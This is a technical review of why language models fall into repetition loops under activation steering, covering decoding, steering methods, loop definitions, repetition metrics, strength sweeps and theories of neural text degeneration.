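# Repetition loops in steered language models and their relation to neural text degeneration

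## How text generation and activation steering work, and what counts as a loop

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it generates text. A modest addition can shift the tone or topic of a reply, or make the model refuse a request. A large one tends to ruin the text, often by causing a repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same word or phrase until it reaches its length limit.

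*EnSToM* (2025), a study of how to keep customer-service chatbots on topic, includes an example of a loop that appeared as steering got stronger. The researchers added a vector meant to make Llama-2-7B-chat decline off-topic questions. The model played a bank's assistant helping a customer set up a trust account, and the customer asked about the history of the Federal Reserve. At a strength of 1, the model politely declined. At 3, its reply began "More or initials initials initials" and kept repeating "initials", a word with no obvious connection to refusal. At 5, the reply consisted of line breaks.

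Unsteered models loop too. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces observations of the problem back to 2018 and credits a 2020 paper by Ari Holtzman and colleagues with making it widely known as "neural text degeneration". Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then came back in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The chatbot stuck on "initials" may therefore have the same fault as unsteered models, triggered by the steering vector, or a different fault that produces similar text.

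### From text to the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce the next token, it first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, while small feed-forward networks called MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

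The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets probability e^z divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. A decoding rule then picks one token, and the software appends it to the text. The model predicts the next token from this extended text, which includes its own earlier output and any words it has repeated.

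Suppose that only four tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability if the logit of "mat" rises to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.973 |
| floor | 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.018 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| moon | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (bits) | | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
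| Tokens that top-p 0.9 keeps | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat", so the same text always gets the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would pick "moon" about 3% of the time. Temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. It is a number that divides all logits before the softmax, and a value below 1 widens the gaps between them, which makes less probable tokens rarer.

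Top-p sampling ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. With p at 0.9 in the original distribution, "mat" and "floor" together reach only 0.881, so "sofa" is kept as well and "moon" is dropped. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) notes that, by default, the llama.cpp software truncates before applying temperature, while the transformers library applies temperature first. At temperature 0.5, truncating first would keep three tokens in this example, and applying temperature first would keep two.

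Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over all tokens, measures how spread out a distribution is. With four tokens, it ranges from 0 bits (one token is certain) to 2 bits (all four are equally likely). In the last column of the table, it falls to 0.21 bits. The probability of "mat" alone now exceeds 0.9, so top-p sampling, which is normally random, discards every alternative and always picks "mat". Chen and Wang call a position inside a loop locked when top-p sampling leaves only the loop's next token.

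### Adding a vector

Steering intervenes in the middle of this cycle. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the residual stream h with a shifted version:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the number α, the steering strength, multiplies it. The layers above then process the shifted vector as usual. The model's weights do not change.

One of the two common sources for v is a difference of averages. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of code safety, where one averages the model's activations at one layer over a set of safe prompts and over a set of malicious prompts, then subtracts the second average from the first. What the two sets have in common cancels, and the remainder should point from "malicious" towards "safe". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024)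 averages the difference over matched pairs of examples, such as a factual and a made-up response. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, or SAE feature, has its own direction in the residual stream, and people usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. *CorrSteer* (2025) steers by multiplying a feature's direction by a coefficient and adding the result to the residual stream. The coefficient is the feature's average activation on samples where the model did the task well, so the feature is added at a strength that occurs naturally.

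The effect of a given α depends on the model and the length of v. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scaled every feature direction to length one and measured the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, so they tried strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A strength of 10 is a substantial change in the Llama model but a tiny one in the Qwen model. In *EnSToM*, v did not have length one, and its length grew from 1.4 at the bottom layer to 59 at the top, so a coefficient of 3 adds a much longer vector at the top layer than at the bottom.

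Studies also differ in where they add the vector. Rimsky and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, and *CorrSteer* starts at the last token of the prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add it throughout the prompt as well as to the generated tokens. Because attention heads use information from earlier positions, steering the prompt can affect each new token through attention, in addition to the effect of the vector added at that token's own position.

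Clamping, which many people also call steering, sets the feature's activity to a fixed value c instead of adding a fixed amount. If the activity is currently s, clamping adds (c − s)v, so the size of the change depends on the current activity. For example, if a concept has activity 2 at one token and 9 at the next, adding 8 gives 10 and 17, while clamping to 10 gives 10 both times. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes a looser version that only keeps the activity between a lower and an upper bound; with bounds of 5 and 12, the same two tokens would end at 5 and 9. The upper bound is meant to stop the feature from exceeding its natural range. Such a limit could matter for loops, because a model that has just written a concept's name ten times may already have a high activity for that concept, and addition raises it further.

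### What counts as a loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give a formal definition. Write w_t for the token at position t. The text is in a cycle of length n if there is some position T such that

w_t = w_{t+n} for all t ≥ T.

The tokens before position T can be anything, but from T onwards each token equals the one n places later. Any multiple of n also satisfies this condition, so the loop's period is defined as the smallest n that does.

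Real outputs are finite, so anyone counting loops has to decide how many copies are enough. Mahaut and Franzon generated up to 300 tokens at a time with Pythia, a family of small and medium-sized research models, and counted cycles of more than one token that repeated at least twice. The typical cycle was about 25 tokens long, except in the smallest model, where cycles were very short. Their rule would have excluded "initials initials initials" because its cycle is a single token, which matters when comparing their results with those of studies that count such loops.

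That example is a single-token loop, at least if the tokenizer treats the word as one token, and so is an endless run of line breaks. A single-token loop has a period of 1, while a phrase loop has a longer period. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of the Qwen model at once and asked it how a car engine works, it produced "high-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure". Unlike a single-token loop, a phrase loop requires the model to produce different tokens in the right order, here "and" after the comma and "high" after "and".

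A third pattern falls outside the formal definition. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked an unsteered Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right. Entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans", though their numbering was correct. Because the numbers keep changing, no n satisfies the equation. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a soft loop, and call verbatim repetition a tight loop. They detect the two separately. A tight loop needs a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. A soft loop needs four consecutive lines with the same content once list markers, capitalization and spacing are ignored. In a check against human judgement on 81 outputs, 88% of the cases the detector flagged were real loops, and it caught 82% of all the real loops.

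They also describe outputs in which a model fails to recall a fact and generates thousands of tokens of doubts and rephrasings about it. Some of these outputs end in a verbatim loop. The others never repeat exactly, so they are not loops in the sense used here, even though they are plainly stuck.

### Measuring repetition

Most studies report a score for the whole text instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The usual one is Rep-n, which *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) defines over n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive tokens:

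Rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

A text with no repeated n-grams scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as repeated n-grams make up more of the text. For n = 4, greedy-decoded continuations of Wikipedia passages in that study scored 0.442, compared with 0.006 for the human-written continuations.

Rep-n is easy to compute and compare, but it measures how much of a text consists of repeats, whereas a loop is defined by how the text ends. Consider an output of 300 tokens with a loop of period 25. If the loop starts at the first token, only 25 of the 297 4-grams are distinct, and Rep-4 is 0.92. If the same loop starts at token 226, it produces three copies before the cutoff and Rep-4 is 0.16, although the model is equally stuck in both cases. A table or a song with a chorus could also reach 0.16 without any loop.

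The choice of n also matters, because Rep-4 can completely miss the repetition in the constellation list. If the number, the full stop, the name and the line break are one token each, every run of four tokens in the collapsed part contains a number that occurs nowhere else. All the 4-grams are therefore different, so Rep-4 is exactly 0 for 41 lines of "Volans". Rep-3 on the same lines is about 0.25.

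Several other measures address parts of this problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) proposes rep-r, the share of a text's length taken up by repeated snippets, which does not require a fixed n. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) finds the n-gram that accounts for the most tokens and reports its coverage, so a single dominant pattern scores higher than many scattered repeats. For program code, *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) adds one count of duplicate lines and another of lines that are similar but not identical. The second count would include the constellations.

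Steering studies can miss loops if they only look for the most obvious ones. The standard detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined flags an output if a word occurs six times in a row, if 21 identical characters follow one another, or if the output is almost empty. It would catch "initials" repeated over and over. At one setting on the Qwen model, it flagged none of 96 outputs, yet only 12 of them had no repeated five-word runs and a reasonably varied vocabulary. Many of the others repeated whole phrases. A low loop rate in a steering paper may therefore reflect the detector's narrow criteria more than the model's behavior.

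### Three possible answers

Even a perfect loop detector would not identify what caused a loop. Mahaut and Franzon used two kinds of prompt to make unsteered models produce identical loops, and found that the models' confidence and the attention heads involved differed between the two kinds of prompt. A loop in a steered model has three broad possible causes.

Steering may only start an ordinary loop. The vector would disturb the text enough for a word or phrase to occur twice, and the mechanisms that keep unsteered models repeating, including attention heads that copy earlier text, would then sustain the loop. *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests a similar route, in which steering suppresses the likely continuations and the model falls back on repetition. If steering only starts the loop, a well-established loop should continue after the vector is removed.

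Steering may also produce the loop by itself. The software adds the same vector at every step, which can raise the logits of the same tokens each time, much as in the last column of the table above. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, a matrix W converts the residual stream directly to logits, and the steered logits are Wh + αWv. The second term does not depend on the text, and as α grows without limit, probability concentrates on the tokens that term favours most. This kind of loop does not require copying, and removing the vector should end it. The mechanism explains a single repeated word more easily than a repeated phrase, because a constant vector favours the same token at every position, while a phrase requires the favoured token to change from one position to the next.

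The two effects may also combine. A push too weak to dictate the output by itself may be enough to cause a loop once the text contains a few copies, even if an unsteered model would get past them. The number of copies needed to keep the model in a loop should then fall as α rises.

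## What over-steered models do as the strength rises

### Early demonstrations

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which steers a model by adding a vector built from contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues followed with an averaging method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) notes that most evaluations test whether a vector changes the intended behavior, and often try only a few strengths. Such evaluations reveal little about what happens when the strength is too high.

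Golden Gate Claude made steering widely known. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot worked the bridge into its answers or spoke as if it were the bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a related Anthropic experiment. Researchers clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest observed activation and asked the model for the best way to a grocery store down the street. Its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge", which was odd but still fluent. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 and publicly available SAEs, they could steer the model, but the outcome depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

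### One feature from weak to strong

In November 2025, a researcher tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The steering vector was the direction of a single SAE feature at layer 15 of 32, scaled to length one. The feature's highest activation on ordinary text was 4.77. Anthropic had reported values of 5 to 10 times the maximum, which here would mean roughly 24 to 48. In the Llama model, nearly every strength above 20 produced gibberish.

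To find the strength at which the answers began to degrade, the researcher added the vector at a range of strengths and had the model answer 50 everyday instructions at each one. The answers ran to at most 256 tokens, sampled at temperature 1. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The researcher also computed three measures without a judge: how improbable the text was under the unsteered model (the average negative log-probability per token), the share of repeated 3-grams, and whether the word "eiffel" appeared.

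The model's behavior fell into three ranges of steering strength. At low strengths, it answered as usual, with almost no repetition and no mention of the tower. In the middle range, the tower began to appear, while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly and repetition rose. This range began at a strength of about half the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, which was around 15. At high strengths, the tower disappeared, fluency and instruction following fell to zero, and the model wrote patterns such as "E E E E E". The letter may be the first piece of "Eiffel", which would make the loop a fragment of the intended concept.

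The researcher sampled every token at temperature 1, so greedy decoding cannot explain these loops. Sampling always leaves some chance that a less likely token will break the pattern, and the unsteered model hardly repeated itself under the same settings.

Across the sweep, repetition had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following. This suggests that most of the disfluent text was repetitive, since fluency would have fallen without a matching rise in repetition if the model had mostly produced varied nonsense. The correlations do not prove that repetition caused the low grades, because all three measures change with the strength.

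To balance the three grades, the researcher chose the strength with the highest harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. Even at that strength, 27% of 3-grams were repeats in a larger test with 400 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. The researcher regarded anything above 20% as a sign of harmful repetition in short answers. Fluency averaged 0.78, compared with 1.55 for an unsteered model prompted to mention the tower. A lower temperature and a penalty on repeated tokens later improved the steered text.

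The right strength also varied between prompts. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at 11. Its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. At every strength in the sweep, the model answered some prompts well and failed completely on others.

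This variation makes average repetition scores hard to interpret. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports averages that rise smoothly. It steered Llama 3.1 8B at a varying share of tokens, p, and measured Rep-3:

| Share of tokens steered (p) | Average Rep-3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.12 |

An average Rep-3 of 0.12 could mean that every text repeats itself a little, or that one text in eight is a loop with a Rep-3 of 0.9 and the rest are as clean as unsteered text. In the second case, each text would start looping suddenly even though the average rises gradually. The large differences between prompts in the Eiffel Tower experiment fit the second case better, at least for that feature.

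### Some behaviors and directions collapse sooner

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* applies CAA to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviors relevant to alignment and sorts the failures into two types, each with its own numerical criterion. Repetition collapse covers the loops, and truncation collapse, going by its name, is text that breaks off too early. Separating the two matters for measurement because an answer that stops after a few words is too short to repeat itself and would lower the average repetition score.

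The study found that collapse can be abrupt, and that how easily it happens depends on the behavior and on the direction of steering. The effect of direction shows that the size of the shift in the residual stream cannot be the whole cause. The vectors v and −v have the same length, so at equal strength they shift the stream by the same distance, yet one can break the text when the other does not.

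Raj found a similar asymmetry at much more cautious settings. For each behavior and direction, Raj chose the coefficient that changed the behavior most while keeping the estimated accuracy loss on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks within a fixed limit. With that limit set at three percentage points, four models answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors: sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj used greedy decoding and reran, with a 4,096-token limit, any answer that reached 2,056 tokens.

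Twelve steered answers still did not end, all from Llama 3.1 and none from Llama 2, Mistral or Qwen2.5. Seven came from the 24 prompts with steering away from refusal, and five from the 24 with steering towards hallucination. Steering in the opposite directions caused no such failures, but the chosen coefficients can differ between directions, so comparing them is less reliable than it would be at equal strength.

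Raj does not report whether the twelve answers were loops. A greedily decoded answer that runs for 4,096 tokens is probably a loop, but the endless doubts and rephrasings that Lazaridis and colleagues saw in unsteered models would also reach the limit. In either case, the benchmark scores did not reveal the problem. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to pick an option, so a model can score well on thousands of them at a steering strength that stops it from finishing an essay.

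Raj also tested random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, and they had almost no effect on the target behaviors. This test used only multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show whether random vectors of that length would also have produced endless text.

How much steering a model tolerates when writing summaries also depends on the behavior. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. Llama 8B's summaries kept their quality at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but steering towards toxicity seriously damaged them at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, arguing that a push strong enough to overcome it also breaks the text. The length of the vectors may also contribute.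 The study did not scale its difference-of-averages vectors to a common length, so a strength of 1 may not be the same size of push for toxicity as for sentiment.

Larger models consistently tolerated stronger steering in this study. Size might partly explain why Claude 3 Sonnet stayed fluent at multiples of a feature's maximum activation that ruined the output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the two experiments also used different features and applied them differently.

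The CAA collapse study also found that steering only the early tokens reduces collapse while keeping the intended effect. This does not show whether an established loop needs the vector to continue, because the steering may have ended before any loop started.

### Late layers are the most fragile

The layer where the vector is added matters too. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) measured how repetition varied with layer and strength when steering models to switch between English, Chinese and Spanish. The study covers seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters and about 1.32 million outputs. At each layer, Srivastav found the main directions along which activations vary and chose the one that best separated two languages. A strength of 1 moved the residual stream by the average distance between the two languages along that direction, and the strengths went up to 30.

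Steering worked in every model, but strong steering of late layers caused some kind of failure in all 20 sweeps. Each sweep went through all the layers of one model for one direction of change. Failure typically began about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the fragile region usually includes more than the final layer. The final layer was clearly worse than the others in 12 of the 20 sweeps.

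The maps differ between models. When the target was Chinese, Granite-4.1-8B stayed fairly stable under weaker steering, but repetition increased at higher strengths in its later layers. Llama-3.1-8B became unstable from the middle layers onwards. Direction also mattered in Qwen 3.5-9B, where 82.5% of outputs steered towards English were in the right language with a repetition rate below 0.5, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese. This measure combines repetition with failure to switch language, so an output that stayed in English also counts against steering towards Chinese.

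Srivastav also measured how much steering changed the residual stream relative to its original length. In the Granite model, strong steering caused especially large relative changes in the later layers, which may explain part of their fragility. Plotting the results against relative change instead of steering strength would separate this effect from the layers' own sensitivity.

A model can score high for the target language even when its text has broken down, because a repeated Chinese character still counts as Chinese. In a test with 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time, and it still answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. Strong steering raised the share of Chinese to 100%, but no output contained a valid answer. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the concept score fell when the text broke down, because "E E E E E" does not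 count as a mention of the Eiffel Tower.

### Do loops and gibberish come in a fixed order?

Braun and colleagues report that as steering strength rises, a model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, then repeats words associated with it. To check for invented facts, they counted how often 25 summaries per setting contradicted the source article. Llama-3.2-1B's summaries did so 4 times without steering, 10 times at a sentiment strength of −1.5, and 9 times at 1.5. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. These summaries could still be fluent, so a model can lose accuracy well before it loops.

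Their examples of toxicity steering show the second stage in Llama-3.2-1B as it summarizes an article about household energy bills. At a moderate strength, the model called the article a joke and wrote near-copies of one insulting phrase about different years. At the highest strength, it repeated a single swear word. When steered strongly away from toxicity, it repeated "and". The swear word fits the description of loops made of words tied to the steering direction, but "and" and the "initials" loop in *EnSToM* do not.

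Other work suggests that over-steered models either loop or become incoherent, depending on the model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) sorts models into three groups by how stronger steering changes the perplexity of their text, as scored by a separate language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so predictable text has low perplexity.

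Models in the first group keep producing coherent text. GPT-2 is one of them, although its perplexity rose from 29.8 to 52.1 when the steering strength increased tenfold. Models in the second group start repeating themselves. The perplexity of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B dropped from 60.5 to 19.6, which would normally count as an improvement, but the model was repeating words, as in "contentment contentment". In the third group, perplexity rises sharply and the text becomes incoherent, often with words from other languages mixed in.

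If these groups are stable, some models become incoherent without first looping, or loop without first becoming incoherent. But the grouping compares only two strengths. A model that is incoherent at the higher one might loop at a still higher strength, and a model that loops there might have been incoherent at a strength between the two.

A forum post about Pythia-1.4B gives yet another order. According to the post, people who steer models know to expect a useful effect at a strength of 1, frequent loops at 5 and incoherent gibberish at 10. This is anecdotal, since the post gives no measurements of steering at these strengths and its own experiment used a different kind of intervention, training a change into the model's weights. The numbers also would not carry over to other vectors and layers.

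Part of the disagreement comes from the word "gibberish", which some authors use for varied nonsense and others for repetition. The Eiffel Tower researcher wrote of "repetitive gibberish". Two authors may therefore classify the same output differently, one as a loop and the other as incoherence.

The intended effect usually appears before the text breaks down, but after that some models loop and others produce varied nonsense, so the evidence does not support a fixed order of stages. Where there are examples of the same model looping at several strengths, the repeated unit seems to get shorter as α rises. The Llama model, for example, went from repeating variations on a phrase to repeating one word. There are far too few published examples to establish that this happens in general.

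### What the repetition scores leave out

Testing that idea would require the period of each loop, but most studies report only a repetition rate or a broader measure of failure. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and attributes the drop to output that is repetitive or does not follow from what came before. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) counts a text as a failure if it does not end within 2,048 tokens, triggers a detector for consecutive repeated n-grams, or has a repetition ratio above 0.5. A loop and a very long but varied answer can therefore both count as failures.

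| Work | Longest output (tokens) | Main evidence of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower experiment | 256, later 512 | Share of repeated 3-grams |
| Braun and colleagues | 50, 150 or 300, depending on the dataset | Variety of word and character pairs |
| Srivastav | 40 | Repeated n-grams and entropy |
| Raj | 4,096 | Answers that do not end |
| *Steering Under Compression* | 2,048 | Missing end or repetition |

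A repetition rate gives little information about a loop's period. A 256-token output that repeats a single token from the start has a Rep-3 of 0.996, while one that repeats a phrase of five different tokens from the start has a Rep-3 of 0.98. The scores are nearly the same, but a constant push towards one token could explain the first loop much more easily than the second.

The length limit also determines which loops a study can find. A cycle of more than 20 tokens cannot occur twice in a 40-token output. The loops that Mahaut and Franzon found in unsteered Pythia models typically had a period of about 25 tokens, so most of them would have gone undetected in Srivastav's outputs. Steered loops may therefore be longer than those found in short outputs.

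Entropy would help to show how firmly a loop holds, but among these studies only Srivastav reports it. Entropy fell in the late layers in 19 of the 20 sweeps. But when strong steering pushed Qwen 3.5-2B towards Chinese, the text could become highly repetitive without a comparable drop in entropy.

The paper describes its measure only as token-level Shannon entropy, so this exception can be read in two ways. If the measure is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the model kept repeating while other tokens remained fairly likely. This can happen under greedy decoding, which Srivastav used, because it follows a loop as long as the loop's next token is even slightly more likely than any other. Sampling might have broken such a loop, whereas the Eiffel Tower loops appeared under sampling. If the measure instead describes the mix of tokens in the output, the exception would suggest that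 the repeated phrase contained many different tokens.

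## Why unsteered models start repeating and then repeat more

Unsteered models loop too, far more often with greedy decoding than with sampling. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured the difference in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2 Large (about 760 million parameters). The model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of a phrase.

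| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and then picks the most probable one. The perplexities come from GPT-2 itself, and one divided by the perplexity gives the typical probability of a token. This is about 0.67 in the greedy text and 0.08 in the human text, because people keep choosing words to which the model assigns low probability.

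The model assigns much lower perplexity to its own repetitive output than to human text. This suggests that the repetition doesn't come from greedy decoding and beam search missing good text to which the model assigns even higher probability. Human text rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid wasting the reader's time by stating the obvious. Training a model to predict one word at a time doesn't account for this property of the whole text.

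Studies of ordinary repetition do not steer their models, so applying their findings to steered loops is an inference. If models repeat because decoding favors probable text, a steered model should loop once the steering vector makes its next-token distributions so peaked that sampling nearly always picks the most probable token, as greedy decoding does.

### Each copy makes the next one more likely

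A model's tendency to produce probable text explains why it writes an obvious sentence, but not why it repeats it. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, and that this held for most phrases they tried, even random ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied this self-reinforcement systematically.

They pasted 100 copies of a sentence after the original, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy, without letting the model generate any text. For example, if the sentence is "I love oranges", the model first has to predict "oranges" after "I love". The second time, it has to make the same prediction, but the text now also contains an earlier "I love oranges". If the probability of "oranges" is higher the second time, the earlier copy is the likely reason.

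The model was a transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. For a sentence of L tokens, they calculated the average token probability in the nth copy:

TP_n = (1/L) Σ_l P(token l of copy n | all earlier text)

They also calculated the share of tokens that had become more probable than in the original sentence. A third measure, the winner rate, was the share of tokens that had become more probable and were also the model's top choice. The second condition matters because a token can rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 and still never appear under greedy decoding.

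A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in each of the three sets of sentences. With more copies, all three measures rose almost continuously until they levelled off. This happened even with random strings, so a sentence does not have to make sense for the model to keep repeating it. But the measures rose faster for the Wikipedia and book sentences, which were more probable from the start, and nearly levelled off after only a few copies.

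This suggests that loops start because greedy decoding produces probable sentences, and an earlier copy raises the probability of such sentences most. At some point the increase is large enough that the model writes the sentence again, which makes a third copy even more likely. Sampling hinders this process because it produces less probable sentences and does not always choose the most probable token. Direct imitation is a poor explanation for loops, since only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before.

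Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, measured how often this happens in text that GPT-2 XL writes by itself, which tests with pasted copies cannot show. They counted recurring tokens that were more probable than at their previous appearance. These made up 44% of the text under greedy decoding and 18% under top-p sampling with p at 0.95. For runs of four tokens, the figures were 38% and 2%. These are percentages of the whole text, not of the recurrences, so sampling may score low mainly because it repeats less, even if each repeat is reinforced just as strongly.

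If self-reinforcement also sustains steered loops, each new copy of a phrase should raise the probability of the next beyond what the steering vector contributes. A vector that makes the phrase more probable initially should also reduce the number of copies needed to start a loop.

### Words that many other words lead to

Researchers disagree about where the tendency to repeat comes from. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* attributes it to language itself. The study simplifies a language model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If B_ij is the probability that word j follows word i, the inflow of word j is the sum of B_ij over all words i. A word has high inflow if many words are likely to lead to it. Generated text returns to such words often, and each time it may continue with the same words as before.

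Greedy decoding is the extreme case. Each word then has exactly one successor, so as soon as the chain reaches a word it has used before, it must retrace its steps forever. The study expresses the tendency to repeat as

R = Σ_k tr(B^2k) / (ζn)^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, ...

ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr(B^2k), adds up each word's chance of coming back to itself after 2k steps, enough to go round a k-step loop twice. Normally, dividing by (ζn)^k makes long loops add very little to the sum. Under greedy decoding ζn is 1, so the division has no effect and the sum can grow without limit. The study also derives an upper bound on R that increases with the highest inflow.

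To lower the inflow, the researchers merged frequent pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and trained a new model. Its Rep-n score was 0.156, compared with 0.195 for an ordinary model with top-p sampling at similar perplexity. Human judges saw little difference, scoring the new model 3.40 for repetition and the ordinary one 3.38.

Xu and colleagues point out that a Markov chain cannot reproduce self-reinforcement. If only the current word matters, "oranges" is equally probable after "love" however many copies came before. The theory allows real models to deviate from the chain, but only by small random errors that average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement always shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

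Later tests also cast doubt on inflow as the decisive property. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) repeated the merging experiment with greedy decoding. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered Rep-2 from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only those that occurred repeatedly within a text lowered it nearly as much, to 43.6%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of high-inflow pairs at random raised it to 52.4%. The benefit seems to come from removing repeated pairs, whatever their inflow.

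Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested whether models end up on high-inflow words. The study started 17 pretrained models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the most common end point was in the top tenth for inflow. Frequent words have high inflow simply because they are frequent, so the study also compared each end point with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. By that comparison, the end point had unusually high inflow in only one model. These results may not apply to longer text, because the models saw only two tokens at a time. In a companion study, widening the window to 16 tokens eliminated self-repeating end points in four of six models.

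If high inflow comes only from the language itself, the theory predicts that steered models will loop on common words regardless of what the vector represents. The loop on "and" in one of Braun and colleagues' summaries fits this prediction, but the loop on "initials" does not. However, a vector that raises one token's logit at every step makes that token a likely successor of every word, which artificially gives it high inflow. The mathematics would then predict loops on whatever word the vector favors.

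### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, by Rep-2 score. They then split each dataset into six parts with the same number of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and that output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training text.

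Sorting texts by repetition may also sort them by subject or style, so this result is only a correlation. To test the cause more directly, Li and colleagues trained models on full datasets but randomly hid repeated word sequences from the attention mechanism, a method they call repetition dropout. The models still had to predict the repeated words, but often could not attend to the other occurrences. As a control, the researchers hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the Rep-4 scores of the greedy-decoded output.

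| Training method | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 27.8% | 52.3% |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 2.1% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

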